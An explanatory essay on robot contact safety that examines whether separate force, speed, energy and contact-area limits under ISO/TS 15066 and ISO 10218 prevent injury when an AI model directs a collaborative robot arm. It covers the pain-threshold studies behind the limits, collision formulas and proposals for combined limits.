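# Do separate limits on force, speed, energy and contact area bound the harm an AI-controlled robot can do?

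## Robot contact, injury and the limits in question

For most of their history, industrial robots worked behind fences, and people entered only when the machine stood still. Over the past two decades, manufacturers have also sold lighter arms that work beside people at assembly benches, packing lines and laboratory tables. Such an arm will sometimes touch someone, by design or by accident, and engineers make this tolerable by limiting the force, speed and energy of the contact. The mode of use called power and force limiting permits contact as long as force and pressure stay under set thresholds. Most of these thresholds come from experiments in which volunteers reported when increasing pressure first hurt. Engineers worked out these limits for robots that follow programs people have written and tested. Some robots are now directed by AI models that interpret a request and choose what to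 pick up and where to move it.

Suppose a technician asks a robot arm at a workbench to tighten a loose bracket. The AI model directing the arm picks up a flat-bladed screwdriver, but the bracket has slipped and pinned the technician's left hand against the bench. The arm has a speed cap of 250 millimetres per second, a force cap of 50 newtons and an energy cap of one joule, and the engineer who installed it made sure that its rounded gripper would touch a person over at least one square centimetre. The arm comes down at 100 millimetres per second, carrying a few hundredths of a joule, and pushes on the back of the hand with 40 newtons. Its speed, force and energy are all within their caps. But the tip of the blade measures about six millimetres by one, so the pressure under it is nearly 670 newtons per square centimetre, where the gripper would have produced 40 at most. The hand cannot move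 away, and none of the caps prevents the arm from pushing again.

Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the introduction of the first specification for this kind of robot use, raised a similar case when presenting it. According to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, she asked of a force-limited robot handling a knife, "is this an acceptable collaborative application?"

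### The two standards

The specification in question is ISO/TS 15066, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in February 2016. It supplements ISO 10218, the general safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 of that standard covers the robot as the manufacturer delivers it, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. ISO/TS 15066 added guidance for people and robots that share a workspace, including force and pressure limits for each region of the body. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) notes that the drafters expected these values to evolve.

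ISO revised both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025 but left the contact limits unchanged, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a critical review of how engineers derive them. The revision moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into Part 2, where the limits now form Annex M. ISO labels the annex "informative", meaning that it is guidance and not a requirement. Work on a successor to ISO/TS 15066 began in June 2025. The successor's first part will cover biomechanical thresholds and data, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body.

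The new Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) changed the vocabulary more than the numbers. It no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, and an application consists of the robot, its tool, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. The engineer therefore has to assess the screwdriver too, and an arm that stays within all its limits can still be part of an application that fails the assessment. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, presents the revision largely as spelling out what careful readers of the 2011 edition already understood.

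The revised text also has legal effect in the European Union. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts to the list of harmonised standards in September, so authorities presume that a machine built to them meets the Machinery Directive's safety requirements that those parts cover. A new regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027.

### What a bound would have to cover

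Separate caps are limits on force, speed, energy or contact area that a system checks independently of each other. They bound harm if no contact can injure a person beyond a stated severity while every cap holds. Testing whether they do requires specifying the type of harm, who is exposed to it, the period and the controller.

Harm here means mechanical injury from the robot or anything it holds. Engineers routinely measure only part of this. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) describes how to measure contact forces and pressures, but it does not cover friction, shearing or falls. A robot may nudge a worker off a step and cause a serious injury, even though the contact passes every force and pressure test.

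ISO wrote its contact limits for working adults in places that exclude the public or restrict its access. Part 2 of ISO 10218 does not apply to consumer products, healthcare or service robots that the public can approach. A company that uses the limits for a household robot may have good reasons, but it is applying them to children and frail people, for whom ISO did not write them.

The period over which harm is counted matters because each limit applies to a single contact. An arm can press on the same spot forty times in a shift without exceeding its force limit. The type of controller also matters. An engineer can run a fixed program through its whole cycle and measure the contacts it could produce, but there is no complete list of motions to measure when a model composes each one from camera images and a spoken request.

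The question is whether an AI model that chooses a robot's tasks, tools and motions can cause more than a minor injury to a working adult during a working day, even if the robot stays within separate limits on force, speed, energy and contact area.

### The physical quantities

| Quantity | Meaning | An everyday value |
|---|---|---|
| Force | How hard one body pushes on another, in newtons (N) | A litre of water weighs about 10 N |
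| Contact area | The surface through which the force passes | A fingertip pressed on a table covers about 1 cm² |
| Pressure | Force divided by contact area | A litre of water resting on a 1 cm² peg exerts about 10 N/cm² |
| Speed | Distance covered per unit of time | A person walks at about 1.4 metres per second |
| Effective mass | The mass a person would feel at the point and in the direction of impact | A 24 kg door feels like 8 kg at its outer edge |
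| Kinetic energy | Half the mass times the square of the speed, in joules (J) | A litre of water dropped 10 cm lands with about 1 J |

In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that force is usually the deciding limit where contact is broad, as with a padded surface or the arm itself. Pressure limits matter most where a tool or workpiece has edges. A robot can estimate force from its joints, but calculating pressure also requires the shape of whatever is touching the person.

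Effective mass is the least familiar of the quantities. The door in the table feels like 8 kg to someone who stops it at the outer edge, and like 32 kg to someone who stops it halfway to the hinges, though the door is the same. A robot arm resembles a chain of such doors, each hinged to the next, so its effective mass varies with its posture, with the direction of impact and with the load in its gripper. Engineers can calculate it as

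m = 1 / (uᵀ Λ⁻¹(q) u)

where q stands for the joint positions, u for the direction of impact, and Λ⁻¹(q) for a matrix that describes how readily the contact point accelerates under a push when the arm is in that posture. ISO/TS 15066 offers a shortcut: half the total moving mass plus the payload. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 3 kg load counts as 13 kg, in any posture.

Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so an arm that moves twice as fast carries four times the energy. Only some of this energy goes into deforming the body part, because a limb that is free to move gives way. That portion is the transferred energy. If M is the effective mass of the robot, m that of the body part and v their relative speed, then

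transferred energy = ½ × (M × m) / (M + m) × v²

A robot with an effective mass of 5 kg moving at half a metre per second carries about 0.63 J. ISO/TS 15066 assigns the forearm an effective mass of 2 kg, somewhat more than the forearm weighs, because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. The formula gives a transferred energy of 0.18 J. The rest remains as kinetic energy of the arm and robot, which are moving together at the moment of greatest compression.

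### Transient, quasi-static and clamped contact

ISO/TS 15066 treats a contact as transient if it lasts less than about half a second, as when the robot bumps an upper arm and the arm swings away. In a quasi-static contact, the robot presses slowly or keeps pressing, as when it squeezes a hand against a table. In many collisions, a brief blow is followed by sustained pressure if the robot keeps pushing. Because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one, the standard allows at least twice as much force and pressure in a transient contact as in a quasi-static one.

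Contact is clamped when the body part cannot move away, however short the contact is. ISO/TS 15066 defines transient contact as contact in which the body part "can recoil or retract", and quasi-static contact as contact in which the robot can clamp it. The half-second figure depends instead on how long the contact lasts, so a quick blow to a trapped hand would count as transient even though it is quasi-static under the ISO definition.

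The difference is also physical. A trapped hand behaves as if it had unlimited mass, so in the formula above the transferred energy rises to the robot's full kinetic energy. For the 5 kg robot this means 0.63 J instead of 0.18 J, three and a half times as much at the same speed. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 changes the permitted force between contact types but leaves the masses in the calculation unchanged. They recommend that engineers use the unlimited-mass version wherever a person might be unable to recoil. In the opening example, the technician's hand is already unable to recoil before the arm reaches it.

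### Pain, minor injury and serious injury

The pain-onset threshold is the force or pressure at which a volunteer first reports slight pain at a given place on the body. This pain involves no damage. A minor injury is damage that heals on its own within days, such as a bruise or a graze. Serious injuries are fractures, deep wounds, crushed tissue, eye damage, and any other damage that needs medical treatment or leaves a lasting effect.

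ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), an unpublished draft report on contact with moving machine parts in general, shows how the lower two levels can lead to different numbers. For impacts that may recur without limit, the draft sets limits of 44 N and 56 N/cm², which it puts below the pain threshold. For impacts that the same person meets no more than once a day, the limits are 120 N and 150 N/cm², which allow a higher risk of slight injuries such as minor bruising. For sustained pressure, the two force limits drop to 22 N and 43 N respectively. The permitted force can therefore nearly triple depending on how often the contact occurs, which a force sensor cannot measure from a single event. The draft does not cover sharp surfaces, contacts above the shoulders or whatever follows the first contact, such as a fall.

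Zanella and colleagues trace most research on serious injury to car-safety and impact studies, which measured the energy a body absorbs before the damage becomes irreversible. In blunt contact, these energies are well above those that first cause pain, so a robot that exceeds a pain-based limit has not necessarily injured anyone. The margin between pain and injury is much less certain for a pointed tool such as a screwdriver.

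### Two layers of control

In an AI-controlled robot, one layer of software chooses what to do, and a separate layer limits what the motors can do.

The choosing layer may consist of several models. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics family, a reasoning model takes in text, images, video and sound and outputs text (Google DeepMind, 2026). A vision-language-action model then moves the arm, working from camera images and an instruction. Either kind of model can fail in ways that a fixed program does not. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions misread instructions, hallucinated objects and unexpected motion plans, any of which could send an arm into a worker's space.

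The limiting layer consists of safety-rated functions, which monitor or stop the robot. Engineers build them to a proven level of reliability and keep them separate from the software that plans motion. One limits the robot to a reduced speed of no more than 250 millimetres per second, and IBF Solutions gives its default reliability as performance level d. On a scale from a to e, this means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Nelson Shea counts more than 20 required safety functions in the 2025 edition of Part 1, compared with only a few in the 2011 edition.

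Developers of the AI models do not offer them as a replacement for this layer. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device (2026) recommends a reasoning model for judgments about meaning, low-level controllers for collision avoidance and force, and hardware-specific functional safety mechanisms. The company's models can also detect people nearby and are designed to stop work when they do, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The survey likewise concludes that such a model should not run a factory robot without certified safety mechanisms around it.

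Because of this separation, a confused or manipulated model cannot override a speed monitor's limit. The drawback is that the monitor works from quantities such as joint position, speed and motor torque, which do not show that the gripper now holds a screwdriver or that a hand is pinned under it. In the opening example, every safety-rated function works as its builders intended.

### Four views

Specialists disagree about how much protection separate limits provide. The view closest to current practice is that contact limits are enough if engineers validate them on the actual application. Critics of separate limits want combined ones, in which the permitted value of one quantity depends on the others, so that the speed limit falls as effective mass rises or contact area shrinks. Others would limit energy and power directly, since energy links the robot's motion to the load on the tissue.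 Zanella and colleagues give this approach particular attention. A fourth group holds that no limit on motion is sufficient when a model picks the task, and would add plan-level checks, which test a whole sequence of actions or its predicted outcome. Google DeepMind (2026) has begun to measure one part of such checks with ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that includes tests of whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls from a vision-language-action model.

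## The view that pain-based contact limits are enough

ISO/TS 15066 and the German accident insurers who paid for much of the research behind it base contact limits on how the body responds to a growing load. Pressure first feels uncomfortable, then hurts, and only after that damages tissue. If a robot cannot press or strike much harder than the point where pain begins, some margin remains before injury. An engineer must check this margin by measuring the likely contacts at each workplace before people begin to work there.

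The insurers act through DGUV, the umbrella organisation of the institutions that insure German employees against accidents at work. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* treats the onset of pain as a sign that mechanical overload is beginning, and uses it as the limit on the strain a worker should have to bear in a collision with a robot. Pain onset is also practical to study. Researchers can ask healthy volunteers to stop a test at the first hint of pain, and can repeat the test at almost any point on the body, whereas no ethics committee would let them increase the load until a bone broke.

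### The first limits, and why there are two kinds

BGIA (2009), the insurers' research institute, set the earliest force and pressure limits, covering 15 regions of the body, from a survey of published studies rather than new experiments. It called them orientation values that later research might change. The limits were based on injury rather than pain. A collision could deform skin and muscle, but it must not cause bleeding wounds, fractures or any injury above level 1 (minor) on the Abbreviated Injury Scale.

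Each body region had one limit for force and another for pressure, and a contact had to satisfy both. The pressure limit protects against edges and corners, and the force limit protects deeper tissue, which bears the full force even when the surface is padded. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide for companies that build and install such robots, adds that contact must not knock the operator over, which a soft surface could do as easily as a hard one.

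Together, the two limits form a curve. If p is the pressure limit, F the force limit and A the contact area, then

permitted force = p × A, while A is smaller than F / p

permitted force = F, for any larger area

BGIA gives the example of a clamped hand, with assumed limits of 135 N on force and 50 N/cm² on pressure. The robot may press with up to 50 N at a contact area of 1 cm² and up to 100 N at 2 cm². From 2.7 cm² upward, the permitted force stays at 135 N.

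Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, suggest a physiological reason why contact area matters. Signals from pain-sensing nerve endings converge in the spinal cord, which passes them on only when their sum is high enough. A few strong signals from a small area can reach that level, and so can many weak signals from a large one. Since the permitted force depends on the area, anyone who checks both limits is already applying a combined limit, if they know what shape will touch the person.

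BGIA also ruled out sharp, pointed and cutting edges wherever a collision could happen, and asked for at least 5 mm between opposite edges of the contact surface. The screwdriver blade in the opening example is only 1 mm thick, so it fails the 5 mm minimum regardless of the force it applies.

### The Mainz study

BGIA had little to rely on except the literature. A 2010 review found that nobody had measured pressure pain across the human body in a systematic, standardised way, so the insurers funded such measurements at the university medical centre in Mainz as project FP-0317.

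Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in metal processing. A motorised press pushed a square plunger, 14 mm wide with rounded edges and corners, into the skin at a right angle. The force rose by 5 N per second at most places, but by only 2 N per second at the temple, the jaw muscle and the neck muscle, which are more sensitive or easier to injure. The volunteers pressed a button as soon as the pressure became painful, and the plunger withdrew.

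The team repeated this three times at each of 29 places, usually over two days. It left out the eyes and larynx because of the medical risk, the female breast because of its sensitivity, and the feet on the grounds that workers in such jobs wear safety shoes.

Force was easy to measure, but pressure was harder. In early trials, a loose film under the plunger wrinkled, and the folds felt pointed enough to produce falsely low thresholds. The team then glued a custom film with 184 sensor cells, each about 1 mm², onto a new plunger. This film could not cover the corners, so the team calculated the pressure there from the trend in neighbouring cells.

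A flat plunger that sinks into soft tissue carries most of its load at its corners and edges, so the peak pressure is far higher than the average. At the jaw muscle, the median volunteer reported pain at 15 N, which averages about 8 N/cm² over the plunger, but the median peak pressure was 66 N/cm².

The force at which volunteers felt pain varied widely. At the pad of the index finger, the median threshold was 58 N, but a tenth of the volunteers felt pain at 35 N or less and another tenth felt none until 102 N or more. Women had lower force thresholds than men at every point tested, metalworkers had higher thresholds than other volunteers at most points, and age made little difference.

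The condition of the volunteers' skin is the most direct evidence that pain comes before injury. In 12,047 measurements, Muttray and colleagues recorded 16 slight bruises, or about one in 750, along with a few cases of irritated or grazed skin. Ten people had bruises, on the pelvis, thigh or calf, and these appeared only from the second round onwards, when the plunger had already pressed on the same places. The team concluded that the pain threshold is a safe limit for clamping and squeezing in healthy people, but warned against simply applying it to people who are ill. This is good evidence for slow pressure from a rounded object, but the study did not test impacts or sharp objects.

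### How the thresholds became limits

Pain thresholds vary so much between people that the standard's drafters had to choose a point in the distribution as the limit. DGUV explains that each pressure limit is the third quartile of the Mainz results, so three-quarters of the volunteers reported pain at or below it. The limit for the jaw muscle is 110 N/cm², but the most sensitive tenth of volunteers felt pain there at 34 N/cm² or less.

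A robot that presses up to a pressure limit will therefore cause most people pain. This is compatible with the argument from pain, because the limits are meant to prevent injury, and the bruise count suggests that injury begins some way above the pain threshold. But each volunteer stopped at their own threshold, so the count does not directly show what happens to a sensitive person at three times the pressure that first caused them pain.

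Only the pressure limits rest on measured pain. The insurers' institute chose the force limits after evaluating 180 literature sources, and according to DGUV they mark the occurrence of injuries below level 1 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. These limits are almost the same as those BGIA published in 2009. The forehead stayed at 130 N and the face at 65 N, while the hand went from 135 N to 140 N. The pressure limits rose steeply after the Mainz study, from 60 N/cm² to between 190 and 300 N/cm² for the hand, and from 20 N/cm² to 110 N/cm² for the face.

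The standard doubles both kinds of limit for transient contact, except at the skull, forehead and face, where it allows no increase. The factor of two comes from two earlier publications. DGUV calls it sufficiently conservative because the literature gives multipliers of at least two and usually more. BGIA had been more cautious for most of the body. On the hand, for example, it allowed only about a third more force for an impact than for clamping. But it allowed 175 N for an impact on the forehead, where the standard allows 130 N.

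The following table gives the limits for nine of the twelve body regions, as DGUV prints them. Where the Mainz team tested several places in one region, the table shows the range. The last column applies the multiplier.

| Body region | Pressure limit, quasi-static (N/cm²) | Force limit, quasi-static (N) | Force limit, transient (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | 130 |
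| Face | 110 | 65 | 65 |
| Neck (sides and nape) | 140–210 | 150 | 300 |
| Back and shoulders | 160–210 | 210 | 420 |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 220 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 180–190 | 160 | 320 |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 280 |
| Lower legs | 210–220 | 130 | 260 |

With these values, the curve bends at much smaller contact areas than in BGIA's example. On the back of the hand, where the pressure limit is 190 N/cm², the permitted force reaches its maximum of 140 N at about 0.7 cm², roughly the size of a shirt button.

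Defenders of the standard can also use the table to answer the opening example. The screwdriver's tip measures 0.06 cm², so its force limit on the back of a clamped hand is 190 N/cm² × 0.06 cm², or about 11 N, but the arm pushed with 40 N. An engineer who had assessed the screwdriver would have rejected it. On this view, the fault lies with the installers, who checked a force cap and a gripper but never the tool.

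### The Magdeburg studies

Most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional when it appeared, because no complete set of verified values existed. The insurers paid the Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, to supply one. Behrens and Pliske report on three studies done under project FP-0430 between 2015 and 2019, with 112 volunteers in five groups.

The studies covered 28 of the 29 places on the body listed in the standard. The physicians on the project ruled out the neck muscle because a load there could affect nearby nerves and make a volunteer faint and fall. They also had the team begin with parts that withstand loads well, such as the arms and legs. The team moved on to the rest of the body only after these tests had shown that painful forces were well below those that cause severe injury.

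For clamping, the researchers used the same type of press as in Mainz, but an operator turned it by hand. For impacts, they built a pendulum that could swing at up to 1.25 metres per second, and loaded it to about 16 kg in one session and about 6 kg in a later one. It struck the same place a little faster each time until the volunteer said "stop". The true threshold lay between the last two blows, so the team took the midpoint. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so they would not tense their muscles before a blow.

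Each device carried one of two probes, either the 14 mm square from Mainz, which represented a fairly sharp part of a robot, or a foam disc 30 mm across, which represented a blunt one. Unlike earlier work, the project produced thresholds for slow and fast contact, through small and large surfaces, in one laboratory. The volunteers' insurer did not have to settle any claims during the period.

The roughly 29,000 results supported the basic reasoning behind the standard. At every place tested, volunteers tolerated more force in a short impact than under slow pressure, and more from the blunt probe than from the square one. But the measured values often differed from the standard's limits, and when they did, they were usually lower.

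Like the standard, Behrens and Pliske took the third quartile as the limit. For blunt, slow pressure on the abdomen, this gave a limit of 60 N, compared with the standard's 110 N. For the back and shoulders, it gave 70 to 100 N, compared with 210 N. The hand results, 130 to 190 N, were close to the standard's 140 N, and the lower leg tolerated slightly more than the standard allows.

The gap was wider for impacts on the trunk. Three-quarters of the volunteers had felt pain in the abdomen by about 80 N, but the doubled limit is 220 N. A robot that stays within the standard's force limits can therefore hit a person's trunk with much more force than it takes to cause pain. This does not show that 220 N injures anyone, since those limits mark minor injury, not pain.

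Part of the gap comes from the factor of two, which the standard applies at 25 of the places the team tested. At 14 of these, the force threshold for a blunt impact was less than twice the threshold for slow pressure. At the breastbone, it was only 1.2 times as high. The fingers and palms tolerated 2.3 to 2.8 times as much force in an impact as under slow pressure, so doubling is cautious for the hand but not for much of the rest of the body.

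The sharpest disagreement was over the Mainz pressure limits. To check them, the Magdeburg team tested a control group of 11 people with the Mainz probe. People felt pain at similar forces in the two studies, but at different pressures. At the jaw muscle, the median force was 14 N in Magdeburg and 15 N in Mainz, while the median peak pressure was 26 N/cm² in Magdeburg and 66 N/cm² in Mainz. The resulting limits differ most where soft tissue covers the bone. The Magdeburg results would lower the limit from 260 to 70 N/cm² for the palm and from 250 to 80 N/cm² for the thigh muscle. The two studies almost agree on the limits for the shin and the back of the hand.

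Eleven people is a small sample compared with a hundred, but there are two other reasons to doubt the Mainz pressures. Behrens and Pliske cite a 2019 South Korean study with results close to their own. The Mainz pressures also fit badly with the pendulum tests. If both sets of results were right, a quick blow would hurt at a lower pressure than a slow squeeze at 18 of the 28 places tested, even though volunteers tolerated more force in quick blows at every one of them.

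The cause of the difference is still unclear. Behrens and Pliske suggest that the Mainz team may have analysed its measurements differently. The treatment of the plunger's edge is an obvious candidate, because Muttray and colleagues calculated the corner pressures and multiplied the readings from the steepest part of the edge by almost four. But the Magdeburg team also had to estimate the corner pressures, so this step alone may not explain the difference.

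Behrens and Pliske strongly recommended their own values for future standards, but ISO kept the old ones when it revised ISO 10218 in 2025. Someone who thinks that contact limits are enough can accept every correction from Magdeburg, because the corrections change the numbers in the table but not the method. It is harder to decide whether companies should keep relying on a table whose pressure values the insurers' own follow-up research rejected.

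### From a force limit to a speed limit

An engineer can set a robot's speed but not the force with which it strikes a hand, so the standard needs a way to convert between a force, such as 280 N, and a speed. It treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. As before, M and m are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, and v is the speed at which the robot hits the body part, which is at rest. The spring represents the soft tissue, and its stiffness k is the force needed to compress it by a given distance.

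After first contact, the spring slows the robot down and pushes the body part forward until both move at the same speed. Because momentum does not change, that shared speed is

M × v / (M + m)

At this instant the spring is at its shortest and the force at its highest. The transferred energy is now all in the spring. Its formula becomes shorter with a single reduced mass μ, defined by 1/μ = 1/M + 1/m, which is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F² / (2k), so the two expressions must be equal:

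½ × μ × v² = F² / (2k)

Solving for the speed gives the contact formula:

v = F / √(μ × k)

The standard uses a formula to convert F, the force limit for a body region, into v, the highest speed at which the robot may hit that region. It derives the formula by assuming that the robot and the body part do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks at the moment of greatest compression and nothing that happens afterwards can change that peak.

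*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the standard's values for the human hand, which are an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm (75,000 N/m). The calculation below uses these values for a robot with an effective mass of 5.5 kg hitting a hand that is free to move.

- Reduced mass: μ = (5.5 × 0.6) / (5.5 + 0.6) = 0.54 kg
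- Force limit for a transient contact: F = 2 × 140 = 280 N
- Highest permitted speed: v = 280 / √(0.54 × 75,000) ≈ 1.4 m/s
- Energy in the tissue at that force: 280² / (2 × 75,000) ≈ 0.52 J

At 1.4 metres per second, about walking pace, the robot carries 5.3 J. Only a tenth of this goes into deforming the hand, compressing the tissue by a little under 4 mm.

If the hand is clamped, the reduced mass rises to the robot's full 5.5 kg. The permitted speed falls to 280 / √(5.5 × 75,000), or about 0.44 m/s, less than a third of the previous value. The energy in the tissue is still 0.52 J, but this is now all of the robot's kinetic energy.

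Even the 0.44 m/s figure depends on how one reads the rules. DGUV lets a brief peak at the start of clamping reach the transient limit, as long as the sustained force then stays within the quasi-static limit. An engineer who applies the quasi-static limit of 140 N from the start has to halve the speed again, to 0.22 m/s.

The permitted speed also depends heavily on the part of the body hit. With the values that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi list, the same robot may hit a chest at about 0.8 m/s but a face at only 0.15 m/s, so a general speed cap of 0.25 m/s would be too fast for a face. The permitted speed is proportional to the permitted force, so the effect of using the Magdeburg values would also vary by body part. They would lower the permitted speed for the abdomen by almost two-thirds but make very little difference for the hand, because their lowest value for the hand, 250 N, still allows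 1.2 m/s.

Small contact surfaces lower the permitted speed in the same way, because the pressure limit then determines the permitted force. If the robot in the example hits the back of a free hand with an edge of 0.2 cm², the doubled pressure limit of 380 N/cm² allows a force of 76 N, and the permitted speed drops from 1.4 m/s to 0.38 m/s. The formula therefore accounts for mass, speed and shape together, if the engineer knows all three. Real collisions may not follow the formula, since living tissue is not a simple spring.

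### Measuring each application

The strongest argument for this view is that engineers don't have to rely on the formula alone. DGUV tells them to start with the situations in which a worker might come into contact with the robot, such as leaning over to watch it, reaching in to clear a fault or catching a falling part. They must then measure the force and pressure of the contacts they select, unless they already have reliable figures.

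The measuring device takes the place of the body part. It has a layer of soft material over a spring about as stiff as that body part, 75 N/mm for the hand and 150 N/mm for the forehead. A sensor records the force at least a thousand times per second, and the engineer can measure the pressure at the same time or in a second run. If either value exceeds its limit, the application fails the test. The engineer then normally lowers the robot's force and speed settings. If the pressure is still too high, they have to change the design, for example with larger surfaces, padding or a flexible gripper.

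Two of the rules make the test stricter than the formula. The first keeps the device fixed in place, even when it represents a hand that could move away. In the two-mass model, the 5.5 kg robot may strike a free hand at 1.4 m/s. At that speed, a fixed device with the stiffness of a hand would register almost 900 N, more than three times the limit. A robot that passes can therefore hit an immovable hand without exceeding the limit.

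The second rule is that only safety-rated functions count toward keeping contact within the limits. If another part of the software keeps the robot slow or gentle, DGUV requires the engineer to switch that part off for the test or assume the highest force and speed the robot could reach. For a robot controlled by an AI model, the engineer therefore cannot rely on the model's usual caution. Contact must stay within the limits even if the model commands the fastest and hardest motion that the safety-rated functions permit.

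The measurements are also only one layer of protection. DGUV wants as few contacts as possible, and wants any unavoidable clamping to affect only the arms and hands. The workplace must be laid out to keep the robot away from people's heads, and contact with the eyes or larynx is never allowed. A trapped person must have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes. Large, angular or heavy workpieces are unsuitable for this kind of work.

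In an example from BGIA, a worker reaches through a window in a partition and holds cables aside while a robot plugs components into a console. In 100 test runs, the force at each point of the robot's program varies by no more than 8 N. The robot therefore treats any larger deviation as a collision and reverses at once.

The robot can hit only the worker's arms and hands, so the strictest limits for those regions apply, which are 180 N for impact force and 50 N/cm² for pressure. At a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the force reaches 180 N after 2.4 mm of compression, so the robot has to stop within that distance. Staying within the pressure limit at 180 N requires a contact area of at least 3.6 cm², and the gripper's jaws provide 4.8 cm².

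The case for contact limits is convincing in a workplace like this one. Few contacts are possible, the engineer knows every surface that could touch the worker, and the robot repeats its movements closely enough that a deviation of 8 N stands out. A worker who gets in the way will probably feel a knock and may have a bruise the next day.

The case depends on the workplace staying as it was when the engineer measured it. DGUV lists program changes, part changes, wear, crashes and repairs among the events that can alter the contact forces, and it expects companies to check the values again. A factory that changes its product twice a year can repeat these checks, but an AI model may change the robot's tool or path many times an hour, too often for anyone to measure again each time.

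## The view that limits must combine mass, speed, shape and energy

A speed that is safe in one posture of a robot arm may be too fast in another, and a heavier load lowers the safe speed further. An engineer who fixes the limit before work begins therefore has to set it for the worst case. Two groups of researchers propose that the controller recalculate the limit while the robot moves. The first, led by the roboticist Sami Haddadin, sets a speed limit that depends on the robot's effective mass and on the shape of whatever might hit the person. The second, based mainly at the universities of Twente and of Modena and Reggio Emilia, limits the energy that the controller can put into the arm.

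### From observed injuries to a speed limit

Force and pressure result from a collision, so a controller cannot set them directly, and a sensor registers them only after contact begins. *On making robots understand safety* (Haddadin, Haddadin, Khoury and colleagues, 2012) therefore relates injury directly to the robot's mass, its speed and the shape of the impact surface.

The data come from drop tests. Researchers drop an impactor of known mass and shape onto soft tissue from a height that determines its speed; a 5 cm drop gives about 1 m/s. They then describe the resulting injury in medical terms and repeat the test with other masses, heights and shapes. For each shape, the results show which combinations of mass and speed stay below a chosen level of injury and which exceed it.

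While the robot works, a program called a motion supervisor applies these boundaries:

1. It takes each point on the robot that might hit someone, and the direction in which that point is moving.
2. It calculates the effective mass at that point in that direction.
3. It looks up the highest speed at which an impactor of that mass and shape stayed below the chosen level of injury.
4. If the planned motion is faster, it slows the robot down.

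Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests of a certain edge put the boundary at 1.0 m/s for an effective mass of 2 kg and at 0.5 m/s for 8 kg. A straight line between these points gives a limit of 0.75 m/s at 5 kg. If the arm moves into a posture where its effective mass drops from 5 kg to 2 kg, the limit rises to 1.0 m/s. If the arm picks up something with a sharper edge, a lower line applies.

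This is a fully combined limit, and it avoids the contact formula's weakest step, treating living tissue as a spring. But it only works for shapes that someone has tested. It is also based on injury rather than pain, so a robot that stays within it may still cause pain. A drop test reproduces a blow, not a sustained push like the screwdriver's in the opening example.

Haddadin's group has since extended the method. *Injury Biomechanics and Safety*, the Technical University of Munich's overview of the group's research, describes later work that includes a "Safety Map" comparing a robot's possible masses and speeds with collision data, a study of how payload changes the result, and motion planners that take injury into account from the start.

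### Why posture changes the effective mass

The supervisor's second step uses the effective-mass formula, m = 1 / (uᵀ Λ⁻¹(q) u). The matrix Λ⁻¹(q) combines the arm's mass with its geometry:

Λ⁻¹(q) = J(q) M⁻¹(q) J(q)ᵀ

Here M(q) describes how the arm's mass resists acceleration of each joint, and J(q) describes how joint movements move the contact point. If a one-newton force pushes the contact point in direction u, Jᵀ converts the force into joint torques, M⁻¹ converts the torques into joint accelerations, and J converts those into an acceleration of the contact point. The more the point accelerates, the smaller the mass a person would feel there. Both J and M depend on the joint positions q, so the effective mass does too.

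The mass felt at the tip of a simple robot arm can vary fourfold with the direction of the push. Suppose the arm has two uniform 4 kg links, joined at a right angle by a free-moving elbow, with the inner link hinged to a fixed base. If someone pushes the tip sideways, only the outer link moves, swinging around the elbow, so the tip feels like a third of 4 kg, or 1.3 kg. If the person pushes along the outer link, that whole link has to move and the inner one has to swing with it, so the tip feels like 4 + 1.3 = 5.3 kg. Against a clamped hand, four times the mass halves the permitted speed.

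The shortcut in ISO/TS 15066 gives this arm a mass of 4 kg in every direction, which is three times too high for the sideways push and a quarter too low for the other. If the arm is stretched out straight and someone pushes along its length, neither joint can turn, and the formula gives an infinite mass. A real arm has some flexibility, so the true figure would be very large but finite.

Zanella and colleagues compared the shortcut with the full formula for the Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm. The shortcut assigns this arm a constant mass of about 5.5 kg, so they calculated its effective mass across the workspace, in 20 directions at each position. For a free chest, the constant mass lowers the permitted speed to 57% of the average under the full formula. For a free hand, it lowers the speed only to 90%, because the hand is so light that the robot's mass hardly affects the result.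 The shortcut is usually too cautious. But where the effective mass exceeds the constant, the permitted speed is too high, and a robot that follows the shortcut can hit harder than the full formula would allow.

A controller can also use the formula to choose postures that lower the robot's effective mass. In simulation, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi also used the motors to change how the arm responds to a push, which lowered its effective mass and allowed it to move faster.

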